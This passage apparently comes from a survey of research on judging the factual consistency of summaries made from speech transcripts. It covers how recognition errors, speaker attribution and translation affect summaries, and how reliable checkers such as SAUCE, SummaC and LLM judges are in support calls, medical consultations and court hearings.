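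Newer speech recognizers still invent text. In *HALAS* (2026), human annotators found invented text in the output of all seven current recognizers tested on recordings of company earnings calls, and a language model rated many of the inventions as severe. Earnings calls are partly prepared speeches, so the problem is not limited to casual talk.

People who listen to the recording can avoid these errors, but according to the survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025), most human evaluations of speech summaries rely on transcripts, which leave out intonation and pauses. The survey also cites evidence that summaries written from audio are more often factually consistent than those written from transcripts.

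Annotators who work from audio can miss more of the key facts, though. In *Beyond Transcripts*, 18 annotators summarized 13 telephone conversations. A language model judged that the summaries written from audio contained 19% of the key facts, compared with 38% for those written from careful transcripts. The audio summaries were also half as long. After four more annotators had edited each summary in turn, the audio versions contained 48% of the facts and the transcript versions 39%. Careful listening can therefore produce a good reference summary, but it took five people per conversation.

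### How much recognition errors change a summary

Summaries survive bad transcripts surprisingly well. The clearest evidence comes from *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), which reviews two competitions in transcribing meetings from distant microphones. It measures transcripts by a version of the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$ counts wrong words, $D$ missing words, $I$ added words and $N$ the words actually spoken. In this version, a word credited to the wrong speaker counts twice, as missing from one person's speech and added to another's. If 10 words out of 100 go to the wrong person, the rate is 20% even though the recognizer got every word right.

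The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each competitor's transcripts of office meetings, which lasted about six minutes, and told it to summarize each meeting in 200 words and say who said what. GPT-4o then rated the summaries against the correct transcripts. Transcript error rates ranged from about 11% to 70%, but most differences between the summaries' ratings were within the margin of error. Summaries based on transcripts with roughly half the words correct and attributed to the right speaker were about as good as those based on transcripts with 80% correct.

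Across the competitors' individual meetings, the error rate still correlated at −0.54 with the factual consistency rating. Some meetings are probably harder both to transcribe and to summarize, which could explain part of the correlation.

The researchers also deliberately damaged the correct transcripts. Removing half of the words at random clearly lowered the ratings. Assigning every utterance to a random speaker gave an error rate of 114%, but the review does not list these transcripts among those with clearly worse ratings. A summary based on shuffled speakers must credit many remarks to the wrong people, so GPT-4o may have given little weight to who said what. That would be a weakness in checking conversations, and it would make speaker errors in transcripts look less harmful than they are.

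The earlier study *Factual Consistency Oriented Speech Recognition* (2023) also found small effects. Summaries of transcripts from a small version of Whisper scored 0.739 for consistency. A recognizer trained to preserve facts raised this to 0.748, close to the score with correct transcripts.

In 2026, Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian from English versions of varying quality. Their checker, SAUCE, breaks a summary into single facts and tests each one against five-line blocks of a careful translation. More than 90% of the facts had support even when GPT-4o worked from automatically transcribed and machine-translated speech, but the summaries' coverage of the conversation's important facts fell by almost half. The results suggest that GPT-4o had shifted to general statements, which are easier to get right.

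One Spanish call shows how speech recognition and machine translation can distort a summary. In the summary of the careful translation, Carlos drove a relative to a visit and received no assistance there, and Ernesto has bought a car. In the summary of the automatic version, Carlos shows a lack of interest and Ernesto is only planning to buy a car. The table gives the call's scores, all measured against the careful translation.

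| Summary based on | SAUCE, facts supported | SAUCE, important facts covered | SummaC, trained version | SummaC, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful translation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Machine translation of a correct transcript | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Speech recognition and machine translation | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The trained version of SummaC gave its highest score to a summary with more unsupported facts than a lower-scoring one. In another test, its scores averaged 0.60 for unreadable strings of word fragments on Spanish calls, but 0.22 for ordinary summaries of Arabic calls. A cut-off chosen on one set of calls would be useless on the other. The simple version, however, separated the unreadable summaries from the ordinary ones.

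Sung and colleagues also criticize SummaC because its scores barely correlate with transcript quality. This is weaker evidence, because a vague summary can be fully consistent and their own consistency score also correlates only weakly with transcript quality (a Kendall correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.68 for coverage).

Small summarizers handle damaged transcripts less well. Abrougui and colleagues had four models with at most 8 billion parameters summarize French debates. Damaging the transcripts cut ROUGE-1 from 44.4 to 29.5 for Mistral-7B and from 33.2 to 19.4 for a small DeepSeek model. The paper also reports that Mistral's ROUGE-L fell from 23.2 to 5.0, but the 5.0 looks doubtful because the same model scored 15.9 on the damaged debates when prompted to work in steps.

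For the best two systems, missing capitals, punctuation and speaker labels did more harm than misheard words. The DeepSeek model, after further training on debates, named all the speakers in 48.3% of debates, compared with 17.2% for Mistral. The same loss of speaker information would affect a broadcast interview or panel discussion, but not a news bulletin with one reader.

### Customer support, consultations and court hearings

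Transcription errors are only part of the difficulty in professional settings. Jing and colleagues treated their transcripts as correct, had GPT-4o plant errors in the summaries, and asked several models to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5. On 51 five-sentence summaries of support conversations, GPT-4's average rating was 4.90 with no errors, 3.23 when one sentence contradicted the transcript, and 2.26 when two did. Invented additions lowered the rating less, to 4.13 when one sentence contained them and 3.15 when two did. HHEM was much weaker on additions, giving an average of 3.27 even when all five sentences contained one.

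GPT-4 rejected some correct sentences and accepted some errors. When it judged sentences one at a time, it gave the lowest rating to 6.8% of the correct ones, a figure that also covers hotel reviews and property descriptions. One of these sentences stated that the customer had requested no further assistance, and GPT-4's explanation was that it did not capture the essence of the conversation. GPT-4 also repeatedly accepted a summary in which a pending card charge would not be dropped automatically, although the transcript said that it would. Later models still have difficulty with changes of meaning, as Ramnath and colleagues found with GPT-5 in 2026.

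Companies also want summaries to interpret a call, for example by saying why the customer was unhappy. Such interpretations often have no established right answer. *FECT* (2025), a benchmark of claims about contact-center conversations, addresses this problem by giving annotators the same linguistic criteria used in the judge's prompt. News summaries would raise the same problem if they explained a politician's motives, but they are seldom expected to do so.

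Evidence on medical consultations is thin. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), several language models summarized medical conversations from both correct and machine transcripts. An LLM judge rated the summaries from machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average, while BERTScore showed no significant difference. The judge's ratings correlated with those of medical experts at 0.816, far higher than GPT-4o's on Gong and colleagues' Zoom meetings. But the ratings cover overall quality on six criteria, including completeness, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the judge finds unsupported statements. The experts also rated the best models' summaries above those written by physicians.

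Gan and colleagues also point out that a doctor writes a medical record from blood tests, X-rays and other reports as well as the conversation, so a correct record may contain facts that nobody mentioned aloud. Court judgments are similar, because the judge also relies on documents that the parties submit. A checker that reads only the conversation will flag those facts as extrinsic errors, as happens with XSum's reference summaries. For a consultation, however, the missing evidence is in the patient's file, which a checker could read along with the transcript.
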